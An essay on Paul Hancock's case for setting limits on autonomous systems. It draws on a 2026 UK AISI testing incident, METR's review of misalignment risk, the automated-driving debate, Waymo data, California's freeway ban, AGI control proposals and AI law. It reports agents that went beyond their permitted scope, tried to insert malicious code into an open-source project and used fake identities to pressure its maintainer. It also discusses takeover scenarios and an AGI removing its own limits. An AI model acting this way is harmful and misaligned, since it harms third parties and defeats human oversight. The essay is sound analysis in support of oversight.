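In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a routine evaluation of their hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems. The testers had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) writes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that they also created fake online identities to pressure the project's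 maintainer.

In October AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the incident had already prompted the institute to change its evaluation protocols. In its August statement the institute warned that harm can come from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope", as well as from people who deliberately misuse models.

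The incident supports Hancock's worry about machines that act with little human contact. It gives less support to his claim about learning, because models like these usually run with fixed weights and can surprise their testers without a long period of learning in use. It also supports using a constraint like the donkey wheel rather than a written rule. Agents went beyond the tests' permitted scope in 10 runs, but an agent without an internet connection can't reach a stranger's project however it reasons.

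The incident does not show whether the agents had goals of their own. People had given them tasks, and an agent can attack a stranger in order to complete an assigned task. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by the four models they tested, which is some evidence against hidden goals, at least in that setting.

Developers can't yet settle the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already run a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called Anthropic's report "far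 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as the models improve, which is a good reason to follow Hancock's advice and set limits early.

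## What limits have been proposed or imposed since?

Hancock calls driving the "wedge" issue. He thinks that once people have given up such a common skill, autonomous systems will spread into many other activities they now enjoy doing themselves. Driving is also where public authorities have gone furthest in limiting these systems, so it provides the best evidence about his proposal.

### An argument among colleagues

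Hancock (2019), in *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, started from the driverless lifts, escalators and airport trams that people already ride, and asked what would change as the same kind of technology moved onto ordinary roads. One of his main concerns was who would be responsible when it failed. He also described human beings as "magnificently disqualified" to monitor an automated car and take over from it.

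*Ergonomics* printed several replies to Hancock. Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology disagreed most sharply. He thought the usual warnings about automation might be exaggerated, and admitted that he had repeated them himself. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, mostly through human error, and he saw automation as perhaps the only remedy for drivers who fail to respond to a hazard. He thought Hancock had dwelt on the crashes automation causes and ignored those it prevents.

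De Winter's best point is that a partly automated car hits a stationary lorry only if the driver and the automation both miss it, whereas an ordinary car hits it if the driver alone does. Suppose a driver misses 1 hazard in 100 while driving but 30 in 100 while supervising, and the automation misses 1 in 100. The crash rate falls from 1 in 100 hazards to 3 in 1,000, even though the driver is far less attentive. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which they may not be. Fog, for example, can blind both the cameras and the driver.

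De Winter also questioned the evidence that people are poor monitors. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a pointer move around a dial and often failed to notice when it jumped two steps instead of one. De Winter considered this an unfairly hard task. He preferred a 1963 experiment in which people listened for a slightly louder hiss against background noise. They missed about 70% of the signals that were 0.6 decibels louder, but only about 1% of those that were 2.1 decibels louder. This shows that people can stay alert for a long time if the signal is clear. But a car that has failed to detect a lorry may give no signal at all and carry on as smoothly as before.

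The other commentators were closer to Hancock. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, is known for the "automation conundrum", which is similar to Bainbridge's point about reliable machines. Colleen Emmenegger and Don Norman drew on Norman's 1990 argument that the trouble comes from poor feedback to the operator, not from too much automation. John Lee wrote about trust and the purposes technology serves. He had earlier argued that people should trust a machine only as far as its abilities warrant. Salmon (2019), in *The horse has bolted!*, argued that human factors has to catch up with autonomous vehicles and other advanced automation.

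Hancock answered that he and his commentators mostly agreed, and that the harder problem was having any influence beyond the discipline's journals. He sent his article, the commentaries and his reply to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Musk had not responded by publication.

De Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma argued in 2024 that Tesla had ignored research on automation's bad effects without any sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) replies that this overlooks recalls by the US road safety regulator. One of those recalls, in December 2023, covered about two million Teslas. It imposed a limit, though mainly on the driver: Tesla had to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, and its software could suspend the use of automated steering by people who kept ignoring them. The same article blames many failures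 more on weak regulation in the United States than on human factors specialists, which also suggests that the specialists need outside backing.

Hancock has suggested a limit of his own for partly automated cars, "command by negation", which pilots already use. The machine announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the human says no, so the driver keeps a veto without having to approve every move. But Hancock doubts that this would work for long in a car, because a driver with half a second to object can't really use the veto.

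### Deaths, injuries and 270 million miles

In his 2020 essay, Hancock asked for data comparing human and automated driving "in exactly the same operational conditions". Until then, he wrote, "safety" could be a weasel word that meant whatever the sellers of automated cars wanted. He also set a demanding standard for the cars, since human drivers in the United States had only 1.13 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2018.

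Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since partly met his demand. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The distance is still rather short for comparing deaths. At the rate Hancock cites, 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over 270 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the probability of having none at that rate is *e* to the power of −3.05, or about 5%, and the probability of one or none is about 19%. So a record of no deaths would be only just enough to suggest that the cars were safer than human drivers in this respect, and a single death would leave the matter open. The national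 rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes rural roads and motorways, where speeds are higher.

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the 82% difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate. Hancock asked where the data were, and there are now a good deal of them, but this comparison doesn't quite meet his demand. Waymo made it itself, and the "comparable" drivers were not driving in exactly the same conditions. They may have older cars, for instance, or drive in weather that a taxi service would avoid.

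The result is compatible with his praise of human drivers. Even if people avoid all but a tiny fraction of possible collisions, a machine can still avoid most of the rest. The result also does not settle his argument with de Winter, because Waymo avoided the monitoring problem by running taxis in which nobody has to watch the road and take over.

### Off the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. According to the same Fortune article, its cars were still running on city streets a week later and giving more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported in *Waymo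 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that the company had issued two recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

This is the kind of limit Hancock had in mind, because it comes from outside and doesn't depend on the software's decisions. A rule in the car's own code against entering closed roads would have the same weakness as the delivery robot's playground rule. Cars kept off freeways don't have to recognise closures there.

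California probably acted reasonably, despite Waymo's good record. The 82% is an average, and Waymo began taking the public onto freeways only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles must have come from other roads. A car can be much safer than a human driver in ordinary city traffic and still do badly at a freeway closure, where speeds are higher and people are working on the road. But if Waymo's cars turn out to be safer on freeways too, the ban will put some passengers back into cars with human drivers, and a few of them may be hurt as a result.

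The ban is also evidence against Hancock's fear, expressed in 2020, that faults in automated cars would get less official scrutiny than faults in airliners because a car crash attracts much less attention than a plane crash. California acted even though, by Waymo's account, nobody had been hurt. But it acted after problems with the cars had occurred, whereas Hancock wants people to set limits in advance. It could also act quickly because driverless cars already needed the state's permission to operate, and most AI systems need no such permission.

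### Controls for a machine that nobody has built

In *Life 3.0* the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an AGI called Prometheus. A small team builds it in secret and keeps it cut off from the internet. The team uses it first to earn money through online piecework, then to run a media empire and finally to take political control of the world. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used Prometheus to ask how human factors specialists could help manage the risks of AGI. They thought the discipline's whole range of methods could be useful, from studying how people share tasks with a machine to predicting how an organisation might fail.

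In their 2019 article on the same risks, the three had called for three sets of controls. The first applies to the people who design and develop AGI, to make sure they build it safely. The second is built into the machine and includes common sense, morals, operating procedures and decision rules. The third covers everything around the machine, such as regulation, codes of practice and monitoring. They wanted all three in place before anyone builds an AGI, because afterwards may be too late.

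This is much more specific than Hancock's 2016 statement, since it at least separates the machine from its makers and its surroundings. That distinction matters in the Prometheus story, because for much of it the machine does what its owners want, and it is the owners who take over the world. Controls inside the machine would not have stopped them, but a regulator who knew about the project might have. "Common sense" and "morals" are hardly controls until somebody can say how to build and test for them.

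In 2023 Salmon and Hancock joined eight other researchers in answering three questions about the risks of AGI and what their discipline could do about them. The ten wrote separately and disagreed a good deal. Salmon wanted new laws, testing and certification, as well as emergency procedures in the organisations that use AGI. Neville Stanton proposed making changes in small steps that could be reversed if the risks were not under control. Scott McLean imagined an AGI that manages a road network and has to balance safety against speed and pollution. He suggested setting minimum and maximum priorities for each goal, so that the system could not abandon one to do better on another.

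McLean's idea is one of the few in this literature that a programmer could begin to implement. A minimum level of safety would work like a speed governor, which allows any speed up to a fixed maximum. But the system would still need an accurate measure of safety, and it might find ways to raise its score on that measure without making the roads safer.

Others questioned whether anyone should build AGI. Nancy Cooke doubted that it was possible and called the attempt a waste of time. She preferred narrow systems that each do one thing well, and pointed out that handlers train a dog to sniff out drugs or bombs, but not both. Her proposal would limit what a machine can do instead of supervising how it behaves, and a narrow machine is easier to test. Developers have since moved in the opposite direction, and a single model now writes software, answers medical questions and books travel.

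Hancock's own answers were the bleakest. He described an "autonomy paradox", in which companies promise that AGI will give people more freedom, but people lose freedom as the machines gain it. He still wanted limits, and cited his 2017 article, but he expected an AGI to try to remove them and thought it would probably succeed, perhaps within attoseconds. He can't have meant this literally, because no computer does anything useful in a billionth of a billionth of a second. He also wrote that professional design standards take too long to produce to have much effect on AGI.

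If Hancock is right that a machine could remove its limits at once, they are not worth imposing. The sensible conclusion would then be Cooke's, that people should not build the machine, but Hancock doesn't draw it. His position makes more sense if machines become powerful gradually, because people could then test each limit on a weaker system before relying on it to hold a stronger one.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

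Mitchell and her colleagues did draw that conclusion for AI agents in 2025. They rank agents by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. They think nobody should build agents at the top level, where the model writes and runs new code of its own. They cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war until people checked one warning system against another and found the mistake.

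Their conclusion resembles Hancock's, but they seem to have reached it separately. They reason from what people lose at each level, such as safety, privacy and accuracy, whereas he reasons from learning and unpredictability. An agent with fixed weights and no memory would therefore fall outside Hancock's definition of autonomy but could still be at the top of their scale. One advantage of their line is that an engineer can check whether an agent can run its own code much more easily than whether its behaviour is becoming harder to predict.

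This limit has not held. Companies now routinely let agents write and run code, because this makes them useful to programmers. A more realistic version would let an agent run code only inside a sealed environment, with no access to the internet or anything valuable. This would restrict the damage an agent can do while leaving it free to work.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, three years before Hancock's panel statement, so the idea can't have come from his 2017 article. By May 2025, when governments discussed these weapons at the United Nations in New York, human control had become one of the main subjects of negotiation. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in 2018, setting two conditions. The system must respond to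 the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects (tracing).

Limits of the kind Hancock proposes can leave a machine outside meaningful human control. A landmine, for example, stays where a soldier buried it, does one thing and never learns, so it is about as constrained as a machine can be. But it fails the tracking condition, because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. The tracing condition is hard to meet if a weapon keeps learning, because there may eventually be nobody who understands it well enough.

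### What the law requires

Most American law on advanced AI requires developers to disclose information but leaves them free to decide what their systems may do. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the two main state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Such reports could help a government choose sensible limits later, but the reporting rules don't restrict how much freedom a company gives its agents.

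The European Union has gone further in one way. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, though these bans depend on a system's purpose and not on how independently it acts. In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would come closer to what Hancock asked for, but it is only a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the government could block dangerous models, require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and would place its own evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The limits on growth would address Hancock's complaint that machines change much faster than people can respond. If Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would still take 18 months to start.
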